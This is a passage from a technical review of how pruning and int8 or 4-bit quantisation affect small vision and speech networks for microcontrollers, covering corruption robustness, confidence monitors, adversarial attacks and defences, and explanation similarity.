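- Rewinding methods train the network fully, delete some weights, then restart the learning rate schedule and train fully again. One version also resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training.
- Initialisation methods never train the weights. They start with a random network and search for connections whose removal makes it more accurate.

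Networks pruned by traditional methods were less robust than the unpruned originals, especially at high sparsity. Rewinding moderately improved accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted images. Initialisation methods improved accuracy on corrupted images the most, but sometimes slightly reduced it on ordinary ones. Networks that were larger before pruning performed better at high sparsity.

The gains extended beyond the 15 standard corruptions. Diffenderfer and colleagues also added faint wave patterns of many frequencies to the pictures. At 80% sparsity, initialisation methods lowered the error rate at nearly every frequency, while traditional pruning raised it by as much as 10 points at some frequencies.

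Diffenderfer and colleagues blame the earlier bad results on unsuitable pruning methods. That may explain why Hooker and colleagues, who deleted weights gradually, found such large losses under noise. It is a poor explanation of the results in *Lost in Pruning*, because Liebenwein and colleagues restarted the original learning rate schedule after every round of pruning, which is nearly the same as one of the rewinding methods that Diffenderfer and colleagues recommend.

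The networks probably explain part of the disagreement. WRN-16-8 is very wide for a task as simple as CIFAR-10, and it tolerated nearly as much weight pruning on corrupted pictures as on ordinary ones. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights and few to spare. Sparsity matters too, since a study that stopped at 80% would have found no problem with VGG-16 on average. But Diffenderfer and colleagues report gains from rewinding at sparsities up to 95%, and the two papers' findings can't both hold for every network at that level. Diffenderfer and colleagues say they don't know why only some methods work.

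Another possible cause is extra training, since rewinding puts a pruned network through several full training runs and its parent through only one. But extra training can't explain the results of the initialisation methods, which leave the weights untrained.

Changing the training pictures helped in both studies. Liebenwein and colleagues added nine of the corruptions to training and retraining, then tested on the others. ResNet-20 regained much of its lost tolerance, although a few corruptions still caused problems. The test was fairly easy, because the nine included types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, and training on one kind of noise helps a network handle another. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against any pruning if the device may meet changes that nobody can foresee.

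Diffenderfer and colleagues used AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training picture. A wide ResNet trained this way and pruned to 96% sparsity classified 91.2% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly, over 2 percentage points more than an unpruned ResNeXt-29 with the same kind of training. Because the architectures differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning, but it suggests that pruning a large network can work better than training a smaller one. However, these pruned networks take about 9 MB each, which is too large for a microcontroller.

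### Int8 under corruption

Xiao and colleagues started each quantisation-aware training run from the same full-precision model. The table gives their results for PACT, a method that learns where to clip the activations. The scores on corrupted inputs are averages over all 15 corruption types and five severity levels.

| Network | Bits | Ordinary accuracy, parent → quantised | Corrupted accuracy, parent → quantised | Extra fall |
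|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 76.6% → 77.1% | 40.4% → 39.6% | 1.2 points |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 71.1% → 71.4% | 32.8% → 31.7% | 1.5 |
| RegNetX-600M | 8 | 73.6% → 74.1% | 35.5% → 35.3% | 0.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 | 72.6% → 72.7% | 33.2% → 32.4% | 0.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 72.6% → 70.4% | 33.2% → 29.7% | 1.3 |

All four 8-bit networks were slightly more accurate than their 32-bit originals on clean pictures and slightly less accurate on corrupted ones, so an engineer who tested only on clean pictures would think that quantisation had improved them. Rounding may not be the cause, however, because the quantised networks also had extra training on clean pictures, which can make a network fit those pictures more closely at the expense of corrupted ones. Giving a 32-bit copy the same extra training would have shown whether rounding was responsible.

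Xiao and colleagues call impulse noise the most harmful corruption for most quantised networks, but it was also the most harmful for the unquantised ResNet-18. With 8-bit quantisation, ResNet-18 lost a further 2.3 points on out-of-focus pictures and 2.1 on pictures with zoom blur, but only 0.3 on pictures with Gaussian noise, the ordinary kind of grain. Heavy pruning, by contrast, did the most damage on noisy pictures. Comparing a pruned network with an 8-bit one on a single corruption could therefore easily favour either, depending on the corruption chosen.

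A camera on a shelf also records nearly the same scene many times in a row. If its predictions keep changing between frames, a light switch it controls can be annoying to use even when average accuracy is acceptable. Xiao and colleagues tested this with sequences of more than 30 frames in which the corruption changes slightly from frame to frame. The full-precision MobileNetV2's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 9.8% of the time. This rose to 10.3% or 11.9% at 8 bits, depending on the method, and roughly doubled at 4 bits.

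Microcontroller engineers more often convert a finished network without retraining. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) converted ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 this way with LiteRT. They measured robustness by mean corruption error. For each of 15 corruptions, they added up the compressed network's error rates over five severities and divided by the total for its uncompressed parent. They then averaged these ratios and multiplied by 100, so a score of 105 means about 5% more errors than the parent.

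Networks that were only converted to int8 scored 105.5 on CIFAR-10-C and 109.0 on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version. Converting networks that had already been pruned, or whose weights had been forced to share 16 values, raised their scores by another 3 to 7 points. Int8 conversion alone does seem to make networks worse at classifying corrupted pictures, but it also raised the number of errors on ordinary pictures, by about 7% and 15% respectively. It therefore made these networks a little worse on both kinds of picture, without making them especially sensitive to corruption.

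Da Silva and colleagues conclude that compression often improves robustness, but the most likely reason for the improvement is the further training that some techniques involve, which the parent networks did not get. Pruning half the weights, for instance, lowered the CIFAR-10-C score to 88 (lower is better). Every technique that involved further training scored between 88 and 92 before conversion, whatever it did to the weights, and accuracy on ordinary pictures also rose.

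Da Silva and colleagues found one combination that failed badly. ResNet-50, converted to int8 after quantisation-aware training, made twice as many errors on corrupted pictures as the original model. Its ordinary accuracy also dropped from 88% to 63%, so a standard accuracy test would have revealed the problem without a corruption benchmark.

*CrowdCC* (2026) compares 26 models that count people in crowds, each at 32 bits and at int8. Corrupting the inputs raised the counting error by nearly the same proportion at both precisions. With Gaussian noise on one dataset, the score for this increase was 49 at 32 bits and 51 at int8.

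### A larger gap at 4 bits

In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) found a clearer case of hidden damage. They rounded the weights of several image classifiers to 4 bits without retraining and left the activations in floating point. Their main example is DeiT-small, a transformer (a design that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another) with about 22 million weights. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell only from 79.9% to 78.9%. The table shows the results at the highest severity of ImageNet-C and the effect of a repair described below.

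| Corruption | 32-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed contrast | 39.5% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.2% | 28.9% | 29.3% |
| Shot noise | 30.4% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Impulse noise | 32.8% | 28.9% | 29.2% |

The 4-bit network scored 0.9 points below its parent on ordinary pictures and 5.6 points below it under changed contrast, so the gap widened by 4.7 points. Results on PACS were similar. The quantised DeiT-small and its parent both scored 96.4% on the styles used in training, but the quantised network scored 4 points lower than its parent on sketches, a style absent from its training data.

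The margin argument explains this well. Damage to a picture brings the scores of the top two classes closer, so a rounding error too small to matter on a clean picture can change the answer. *LoopQ* (2026) gives the same explanation for losses in large quantised models that control robots.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues picked these worst cases from a longer list, so the average loss is probably smaller. The losses are much larger at 3 bits. DeiT-small still got 73.6% of ordinary pictures right, about 6 points below its parent model, but its average accuracy over the four corruptions fell from 34% to 12%. At 2 bits it failed on ordinary pictures too.

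ResNet-50 lost far less, only 0.15 points under impulse noise, but probably only its final layer was quantised. The "4-bit" file shrank from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, whereas rounding every weight to 4 bits would have cut it to about an eighth of its original size. Converting the final layer alone, which holds 2 million of the network's 25.6 million weights, would save about as much as was observed. On PACS, where the final layer is tiny, the file didn't shrink at all. The result is therefore almost no evidence of how quantised convolutions behave, and most microcontroller networks consist of convolutions.

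The repair is a small add-on to the final layer. That layer multiplies a list of features, u, by a table of weights, W, to get a score for each class. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues leave W alone and add a correction:

scores = W u + (α/r) B A u

A reduces the features to r numbers, B turns those into one correction per class, and α scales the corrections. With r = 64, the add-on increases the DeiT-small file from 26.2 to 26.5 MB. B starts at zero, so the correction has no effect at first. Training adjusts only A and B, using 5% of the ordinary ImageNet training images and no corrupted ones. In some runs, the add-on also learned to imitate the 32-bit parent model's outputs.

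The add-on regained 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost under changed contrast, but at most a tenth of the loss under each kind of noise. On PACS sketches it regained 1.2 of the 4 points lost with the parent's help, and less than 0.1 without it. On paintings, the add-on did better without the parent. Each published PACS headline figure in this comparison matches the best of the three training settings, so a user who had to pick a setting in advance might get a worse result.

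On ResNet-50, the add-on raised accuracy under impulse noise from 19.7% to 27.0%, although quantisation had barely reduced that network's accuracy, so the add-on must have corrected a weakness that the parent already had. Part of the gain in DeiT-small may have the same explanation. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues could have checked this by fitting the add-on to the 32-bit parent, but they report no such test.

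The separate add-on would be pointless on a microcontroller network. A keyword spotter with 64 features and 12 outputs has only 768 weights in its final layer, and an engineer can retrain all of them before conversion without increasing the network's memory use.

### Almost no direct evidence at microcontroller size

None of these corruption tests compares an int8 network small enough for a microcontroller with its uncompressed original. The smallest int8 networks tested are versions of MobileNetV2, whose weights alone take about 3 MB, several times the flash memory of a typical microcontroller. ResNet-20 would fit, but Liebenwein and colleagues pruned it without quantising it.

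The closest substitute for a test on corrupted images comes from the Wake Vision person detector, whose scores on dark pictures and distant people hardly changed after int8 conversion. Using real difficult conditions instead of simulated ones makes the result more convincing, but the detector is too big for most chips.

A reasonable guess is that int8 conversion lowers a small network's accuracy on corrupted inputs by about a point, as it did for the 8-bit MobileNetV2. The guess could be badly wrong for a compact design that converts poorly, as some of Rane's phone networks did.

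### Does the network know when it is wrong?

A device that can't recognise anything through a fogged lens can still be useful if it notices the problem. The obvious signal is the network's confidence, the probability it gives its chosen class. A network is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of inputs in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

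*QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) measured this on four small ResNets with one to four stacks of layers. The three-stack version is the MLPerf Tiny image classifier.

| Stacks | Accuracy, ordinary | Calibration error, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.03 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.03 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.04 | 27% | 0.25 |
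| 4 | 89% | 0.06 | 25% | 0.43 |

All four networks are well calibrated on ordinary pictures. The largest is right only a quarter of the time on corrupted ones, yet its average confidence is around 68%. Ghanathe and Wilton conclude that smaller networks are less overconfident. The table supports this for the reduction from four stacks to three, but the calibration error stops falling with fewer than three.

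These networks were small from the start, so testing them can't reveal how compression affects calibration. One study that does address this, by Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), found that pruning already trained image classifiers improved both calibration and robustness to corruption, according to a summary by Da Silva and colleagues. It is still unknown whether int8 conversion makes a microcontroller network more or less overconfident. This matters because tracking the network's confidence is the way of monitoring a device that takes the fewest resources.

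Ghanathe and Wilton's monitor gives the network several extra output layers and averages their predictions. Averaging helps only if the outputs differ, so during training each extra layer receives weights from a temporary exit at a different depth in the network. The engineer removes these exits before deployment. Once deployed, the device tracks the average confidence of its last 100 predictions and raises an alarm when that average falls below a threshold.

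They ran it on two microcontrollers, one with 512 KB of working memory and 2 MB of flash, and the other with 64 KB of working memory and 256 KB of flash. On the larger board, it was 31% faster than a method that keeps its early exits and 47% faster than an ensemble of separate networks. Neither alternative fitted on the smaller board for CIFAR-10, although the ensemble was only 1.9 KB too large.

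Ghanathe and Wilton tested how well their monitor detects drops in accuracy. They counted a drop when accuracy over a window of 100 predictions was at least three standard deviations below normal. They scored each monitor by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 if it detects every drop without a false alarm. On corrupted speech commands, their monitor scored 0.61 and the unmodified network's own confidence scored 0.52. On corrupted handwritten digits, the scores were 0.63 and 0.54. Their monitor did better on both, but both monitors still miss many drops or raise many false alarms.

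The extra outputs helped even less with judging single predictions on speech. The plain keyword spotter's confidence was higher on a right answer than on a wrong one 90% of the time, and the monitor raised that only to 91%, so an engineer short of memory could reasonably leave it out.

*TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that tracks how predictions change over time instead of using extra outputs. It stores the last 16 to 20 predictions and compares the current one with those one, two and four steps earlier. Its risk score combines how far the class probabilities have moved, how far the internal features have moved, whether the label has changed, and how low the confidence is. When the score is high compared with past scores, the device withholds its prediction, up to a limit on how often it may do so. *SNAP-UQ* (2025) describes another monitor for small networks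 and also uses corrupted pictures as a test.

On the same two boards, Lamaakal and colleagues report scores of 0.66 on corrupted digits and 0.63 on corrupted speech, slightly above Ghanathe and Wilton's. The appendix to Lamaakal and colleagues' paper gives 0.62 for both, which removes most of the lead. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the time saved on the larger board compared with the competing early-exit method: 43% for speech and 29% for pictures in one passage, and 27% in another.

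The comparison is also slightly uneven. Lamaakal and colleagues set the weights of their four signals using labelled examples that included corrupted inputs, which should help their monitor detect the same kinds of corruption, such as fog. Ghanathe and Wilton used only ordinary training data.

Benchmark pictures are also a strange test for a monitor that depends on time. If CIFAR-10 pictures arrive in random order, the right label changes nine times out of ten, so a sudden change is not a useful warning sign. Most frames from a real camera resemble the one before, so the method might work better there than in the published tests. But a threshold that follows past scores could also adjust to a fault. If the lens stays fogged for a week, high risk scores become normal, and the device may go back to answering most of the time.

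## Attack tests: whether 8-bit models resist adversarial inputs

Fog and sensor noise damage an image at random, whereas an attacker picks the change that does the most harm, and that change can be too small to see. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) reports that int8 remains the practical choice on microcontrollers, so tests at 8 bits matter most here.

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and several encouraging results for int8 models come from attacks that failed for reasons unrelated to robustness.

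### What an attacker may know

Researchers classify attacks by the information the attacker needs. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can calculate gradients directly. In a grey-box attack, the attacker sees only the confidence score for each class, and usually has to make small changes to the input to find out which way the scores move. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the final label.

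Transferred attacks get around these limits, because the attacker needs full access only to the network used to make the examples.

### Why rounding hides the gradient

Rounding causes gradient masking. Suppose a network rounds an activation to the nearest 0.1, and an attacker estimates the slope by moving the activation up and down by 0.0001. At 0.43, both values round to 0.4, so the estimated slope is 0. At 0.45, one value rounds to 0.4 and the other to 0.5, so the estimate is 0.1 / 0.0002 = 500. Without rounding, the slope would be 1 in both places. Calculating the slope exactly doesn't help, because it is undefined at the jumps and zero everywhere else.

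Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, showed this at very low precision. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, quantising either the weights alone or both the weights and activations to 1 to 4 bits, and ran two attacks on them in software. ZOO estimates the gradient from confidence scores. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack used a gradient calculated as if there were no rounding. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

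| Network | ZOO | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0% | 3% |
| 1- to 4-bit weights only | 0% | 5–6% |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 56% | 11% |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 83% | 6% |
| 3-bit weights and activations | 76% | 9% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 73% | 5% |

The 2-bit network is nearly as fragile as the full-precision one under the C&W attack, but testing with ZOO alone would make it look very resistant. This misleading result comes from rounding the activations, since rounding the weights alone gave no protection against either attack.

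### Three microcontroller models at 8 bits

Microcontroller software rarely supports such low bit-widths, so the 2019 results don't cover the ordinary int8 model. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested three image classifiers that fit on a microcontroller. Two perform the MLPerf Tiny tasks of CIFAR-10 classification and person detection, and the third recognises four coffee plant diseases. They converted each trained network to 16 and 8 bits without retraining, and ran their experiments on real microcontroller boards. Int8 conversion lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.3% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.3% to 91.0% on person detection, and left it unchanged at 97.0% on coffee plants.

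They used ten attacks: six white-box, two grey-box and two black-box. The microcontroller format rules out exact gradients, so they made the white-box examples on the parent model and transferred them. They ran the other four attacks both directly and by transfer. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and includes two versions of the Square attack, which tries square patches of altered pixels.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Parent, direct | Int8, direct | Int8, transferred from parent |
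|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, limit on each colour value | Scores | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Square, limit on total change | Scores | 47.3% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| ZOO | Scores | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Boundary | Label | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | Label | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

In the first row, accuracy under direct attack is 6.1% for the parent model and 82.3% for the int8 model, but adversarial examples made on the parent cut the int8 model's accuracy to 29.9%. Examples made for a different network should normally work worse than ones made for the target, so the direct attack must have missed many adversarial examples. ZOO failed even more clearly. On average it changed no pixels in the int8 model's images, so the 87.5% accuracy under ZOO is the model's ordinary accuracy.

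Costa and Pinto also measured the masking by estimating the CIFAR-10 models' gradients from small changes to the input and counting how many estimates were exactly zero. On average, 70% were zero for the parent model, 73% for the 16-bit model and 88% for the 8-bit model. A score-based attack therefore gets a usable direction from about 12% of the estimates on the 8-bit model, compared with 30% on the parent.

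The same pattern appeared in person detection. The first Square attack left the parent with 37.6% accuracy and the int8 model with 86.0%, but transferred examples cut the int8 model's accuracy to 67.7%. Both label-only attacks failed completely on this task, even against the parent. Their failure points to weaknesses in the attacks and their settings, because other attacks made both versions of the detector wrong almost every time.

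### Which transferred attacks survive rounding

The six white-box attacks gave very different results after transfer, and much of the difference is explained by how much each attack changed the picture. The table covers the five attacks with published averages, including two versions of one of them, all tested on CIFAR-10. The second column shows the total change to a picture divided by its 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

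| Attack | Average change per value | Parent | 16-bit | Int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.0006 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% |
| C&W, smallest total change | 0.0010 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| DeepFool | 0.0010 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| JSMA | 0.0018 | 0.0% | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0030 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| C&W, smallest change to any value | 0.0044 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

If an int8 model stores each colour value in 256 levels, one level is about 0.004. Rounding erases changes below 0.002 and enlarges those slightly above it to a full level. EAD, DeepFool and the first C&W attack mostly make changes small enough for rounding to erase. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, could change each value by up to 0.004, or about one level. Its examples worked almost as well on the int8 model as on the parent. On person detection, they reduced accuracy to 1.3% for the parent and 2.2%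 for the int8 model. On coffee plants, with a larger limit of 0.009, they reduced it to 6.0% and 9.5%.

Costa and Pinto saw the effect of rounding again when they gradually strengthened another attack, PGD, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient. On CIFAR-10 and coffee plants, the parent and 16-bit models lost accuracy smoothly and together, while the int8 model lost it in sudden drops.

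Some of this protection comes from rounding the input picture rather than from compressing the network. An ordinary camera already outputs 256 levels per colour value, so in a real product the uncompressed parent network would receive the same rounded picture. A fair comparison would give both networks adversarial pictures in that format.

Rounding the input only partly explains why adversarial examples transfer poorly. The 16-bit models round in far finer steps, yet the 16-bit CIFAR-10 model classified 46.1% of the DeepFool examples correctly. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the parent, so its examples lie just past the parent's decision boundary, and a tiny shift in that boundary puts many of them back on the correct side. The label-only attacks also stop near the boundary, which probably explains why they transferred poorly even when their changes were large. Bernhard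 and colleagues found that adjusting the C&W attack to push further past the boundary made its examples transfer better.

Costa and Pinto offer another explanation, that quantisation changes the gradient's direction. They converted the quantised models back to floating point and compared their gradients with the parent model's. On coffee plants the gradients were almost parallel, with a similarity of 0.99, but on the other two tasks the similarity was 0.00, even at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure is hard to believe, because AutoAttack's examples transferred almost perfectly to those models and should have transferred badly if the gradients had nothing in common.

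### Are int8 models harder to push over the boundary?

Costa and Pinto conclude that int8 models are generally more robust because, as Gorsline and colleagues' geometric model predicts, a typical input lies further from the decision boundary. Their main evidence is how much the label-only attacks had to change an input. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary attack fooled the parent and the int8 model about equally often, but the changes averaged 0.19 in length for the parent and 1.38 for the int8 model. On coffee plants, the averages were 7.15 and 25.56.

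Their own transferred attacks contradict this reading. AutoAttack's perturbations had an average length of only 0.17 and still cut the int8 CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 9.8%. Most pictures must therefore have an adversarial example about that close, which the Boundary attack failed to find. On coffee plants, AutoAttack's perturbations had an average length of 2.87, about a ninth of what the Boundary attack used on the int8 model.

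Attacking an int8 model takes more work for someone who has only the device. Conversion gives little protection against someone who has the parent model, which is a realistic threat when a product uses a publicly available model. The results show no sign that conversion makes these models more fragile, but they could hardly have shown this because the parent models had almost no robustness to lose, keeping between 0% and 7% accuracy under the strongest attacks.

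### Defences before and after quantisation

Costa and Pinto tested six defences. Four change how the parent learns, and two clean the picture before the network sees it. The best known is adversarial training, which replaces the usual training goal with

minimise the average, over training examples, of the highest loss that any allowed change can cause

Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to alter the training pictures at each step, and the network learns the right labels for the altered versions. Sinkhorn adversarial training also pulls the network's internal representations of the original and altered pictures closer together. Ensemble adversarial training uses altered pictures made on other networks. Defensive distillation trains a student network on a teacher network's softened probabilities. None of the four defenses adds memory or computation to the device, but most reduce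 accuracy. The table gives int8 accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Person detection | Coffee plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 81.8% | 78.5% | 96.0% |
| Sinkhorn adversarial | 81.3% | 77.9% | 95.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 85.6% | 74.8% | 97.4% |
| Defensive distillation | 82.6% | 82.9% | 95.0% |

Adversarial training with PGD lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.5 points on person detection, which would put both models below the MLPerf Tiny thresholds of 85% and 80%. The adversarially trained models had nearly the same accuracy before and after quantisation to int8, so quantisation did not cause the drop. These networks may be too small to learn both the task and resistance to attack.

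In exchange, the int8 CIFAR-10 model's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 73.2% under transferred AutoAttack, but only from 5.6% to 18.0% under the stronger C&W attack. C&W changed each value by about 0.011 on average, more than the 0.008 allowed during training.

Testing a defense against only one attack can be misleading. With defensive distillation, the int8 CIFAR-10 model kept 65.7% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 5.0% under C&W, which needed no larger changes to the images than it had without distillation.

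Costa and Pinto count a defence as successful if accuracy under attack stays within 20 points of the undefended model's ordinary accuracy. Every training defence that met this standard on the parent model also met it at 16 and 8 bits. An engineer can therefore train a robust parent, then convert it in the usual way. This may not hold at lower precision. Costa and Pinto cite Song and colleagues (2020), who found that adversarially trained networks with fewer than 5 bits were more vulnerable than their full-precision equivalents.

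The one clear case of lower accuracy after conversion is hard to interpret because the attack changed the int8 model's images more than the parent's. Under the Square attack with a limit on the total change to each image, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 parent had 63.5% accuracy and the int8 version 54.0%. The average change was 0.82 for the parent but 2.23 for the int8 version, even though the attack was set to cap it at 1.

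The picture-cleaning defences are less dependable after quantisation. Pixel Defend uses a second network to rebuild each picture. Against GeoDA, it kept accuracy at 78.8% for the CIFAR-10 parent but 37.5% for the int8 model, probably because GeoDA had changed the int8 model's pictures much more. It is also impractical because the second network has more than 2 million parameters.

Feature Squeezing only reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the picture, which some microcontrollers can do quickly enough. It raised the int8 CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under transferred AutoAttack from 9.8% to 70.6%, but accuracy on coffee plants was only 14.4% with the defence. Its figures for person detection look unreliable, because the detector scored about 97% on ordinary pictures with the defence and 91% without it, and smoothing should not improve accuracy that much.

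Costa and Pinto tested both cleaning defences only on examples made against undefended networks. An attacker who knew about the cleaning could design changes that survive it, so these scores are probably too high.

### Imitating the model on the device

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker with neither the parent model nor the confidence scores could succeed using only the device's labels. They trained a copy to imitate the deployed model, made adversarial examples on the copy, and tried them on the original. The targets were the MLPerf Tiny networks for CIFAR-10 and person detection. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The table shows the more damaging of two attacks in each case.

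| Task | Version | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Int8 | 85.3% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 84.8% | 40.2% |
| Person detection | Int8 | 86.1% | 73.4% |
| Person detection | Full precision | 86.5% | 74.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the copies agreed with the int8 model on only about 83% of pictures, but adversarial examples made with them still cut its accuracy by 47.3 points.

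Huckelberry and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised models, because the full-precision models lost almost as much accuracy. The difference on CIFAR-10 is 2.7 points on 1,000 test pictures, which could be chance. They base the claim on a comparison with Costa and Pinto's figures, in which the score-based attacks did much better against full-precision models than against int8 ones. Gradient masking explains that gap. The comparison is also uneven, since Costa and Pinto's Square attack could change each value by only 0.015, about half of Huckelberry and colleagues' limit. The imitation attack does show that int8 conversion offers no protection once an attacker avoids the masked gradient.

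The person detector lost only 12.7 points of accuracy. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a network with two classes has a simpler decision boundary, so an image has to be changed more to cross it. A more likely reason is that the adversarial examples were made on copies less accurate than the detector, which scored 70% to 72% on a task where it scored about 86%. When Costa and Pinto made their examples on the network the detector was actually compressed from, changes an eighth as large left the int8 version with 2.2% accuracy.

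The attacker must have physical access to the device, feed pictures straight into it in place of the camera's, and observe its answers. The study used 50,000 queries, which would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours depending on the board and the task. The pictures came from the target's training dataset, which the maker of a commercial doorbell would normally keep private. A copy trained on other pictures might be worse. Huckelberry and colleagues warn that stickers and printed clothing could fool cameras, but they tested only digital changes, as did Costa and Pinto. A printed pattern also has to work from different distances and in different light.

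In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rated adversarial examples a medium threat to these devices, at 4.2 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, partly because attackers need physical access. They counted about 347 publications on TinyML between 2015 and 2023, of which 9 dealt with security. A supplier can also prepare a model so that quantisation triggers bad behaviour, which is a good reason to test the int8 version as well as the parent.

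### Pruned networks under attack

Pruning doesn't add the steps that rounding creates in a network's function, so gradient masking should be less of a problem. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) compares a dense image classifier with one that has had 80% of its weights removed, on PACS and OfficeHome, another collection of objects in several styles. The sparse network did better at nearly every attack strength. The method deletes weights that respond strongly to differences in style, and the paper suggests that attackers may exploit the same weights. If so, the benefit depends on which weights are removed, and deleting the smallest ones may not provide it. Both attacks in the comparison follow the gradient, so the results don't show how the sparse network would fare against other kinds.

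*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which is mainly about reinforcement learning, cites earlier image classification results in which networks with up to about 96% of their weights removed outperformed the originals under attack. Such findings depend heavily on how the networks were trained. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 50 papers and found 26 methods for pruning a network while keeping it robust. Nearly all of these methods use adversarial training, so their results apply to networks that already resisted attack before pruning, which ordinary keyword spotters and person detectors do not.

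The scores in the original papers are also hard to compare, because the papers used different attacks and settings. Piras and colleagues consider a single attack with default settings an unreliable test, and they retested existing pruning methods with the same stronger attacks on each. Only half of the 26 methods can remove whole filters or other regular blocks of weights, the kind of pruning most useful on a microcontroller.

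## Comparisons of explanations before and after compression

A network's gradient can show which pixels a prediction depended on. Researchers use such explanations to check whether a compressed network still relies on the same features as the original. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests on photographs and on networks too large for a microcontroller.

### How Grad-CAM and LIME work

Grad-CAM starts at the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the picture to a coarse grid, often 7×7 cells. Each channel of that layer has one value per cell and responds to some pattern, such as wheels. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score y of the chosen class would rise if each value rose slightly, then averages these gradients over the grid to get a weight for each channel:

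w_k = average over cells of ∂y/∂A_k

where A_k is the output of channel k. It multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together and sets negative totals to zero:

map = max(0, sum over channels of w_k × A_k)

Suppose the class is "bicycle". In one cell, a wheel channel has a value of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and a grass channel has a value of 2 and a weight of −0.4. The total is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. A cell with the same grass value and no wheel gets −0.8, which the software sets to 0. The software then stretches the grid over the picture as a heat map.

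LIME treats the network as a black box. It divides the picture into patches, makes many copies with a random selection of patches hidden, and runs the network on every copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

confidence ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

where z is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A coefficient of 0.3 for the patch with the wheel means that showing the wheel raises the network's confidence by about 0.3. Because the copies are random, two runs of LIME on the same network and picture can produce different maps. Grad-CAM has no random step.

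### Measuring similarity and faithfulness

The usual measure of explanation similarity is the correlation between two maps. It is 1 if they rise and fall together, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Another measure takes the most important 20% of pixels in each map and divides the number in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random maps would score about 0.11, because about 4% of the picture's pixels would be in both sets and 36% in at least one.

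Deletion and insertion tests measure faithfulness. The deletion test blacks out pixels in order of importance and averages the network's confidence along the way, so a low score is good. The insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. The faithfulness gap is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

An explanation map can score well on similarity even if it contains no information. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, 2026) compared maps from a skin-lesion classifier before and after slight changes to the picture. Shrinking the map to a single value gave a perfect similarity score of 1.00 but a faithfulness score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full 7×7 map scored 0.82 for similarity and 0.94 for faithfulness.

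### Rounding the weights of five networks

In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) rounded the weights of five image classifiers to 8 and 4 bits without retraining. The smallest, MobileNetV2, has more than 2 million weights, and the largest, VGG19, has about 140 million. Each network learned two tasks, telling pizza from steak in 1,250 photographs and telling bicycles from "bikes" (presumably motorbikes) in 1,000 photographs from Bangladesh. The table gives the average correlation between each rounded network's maps and the original network's.

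| Network | Grad-CAM, int8 | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, int8 | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
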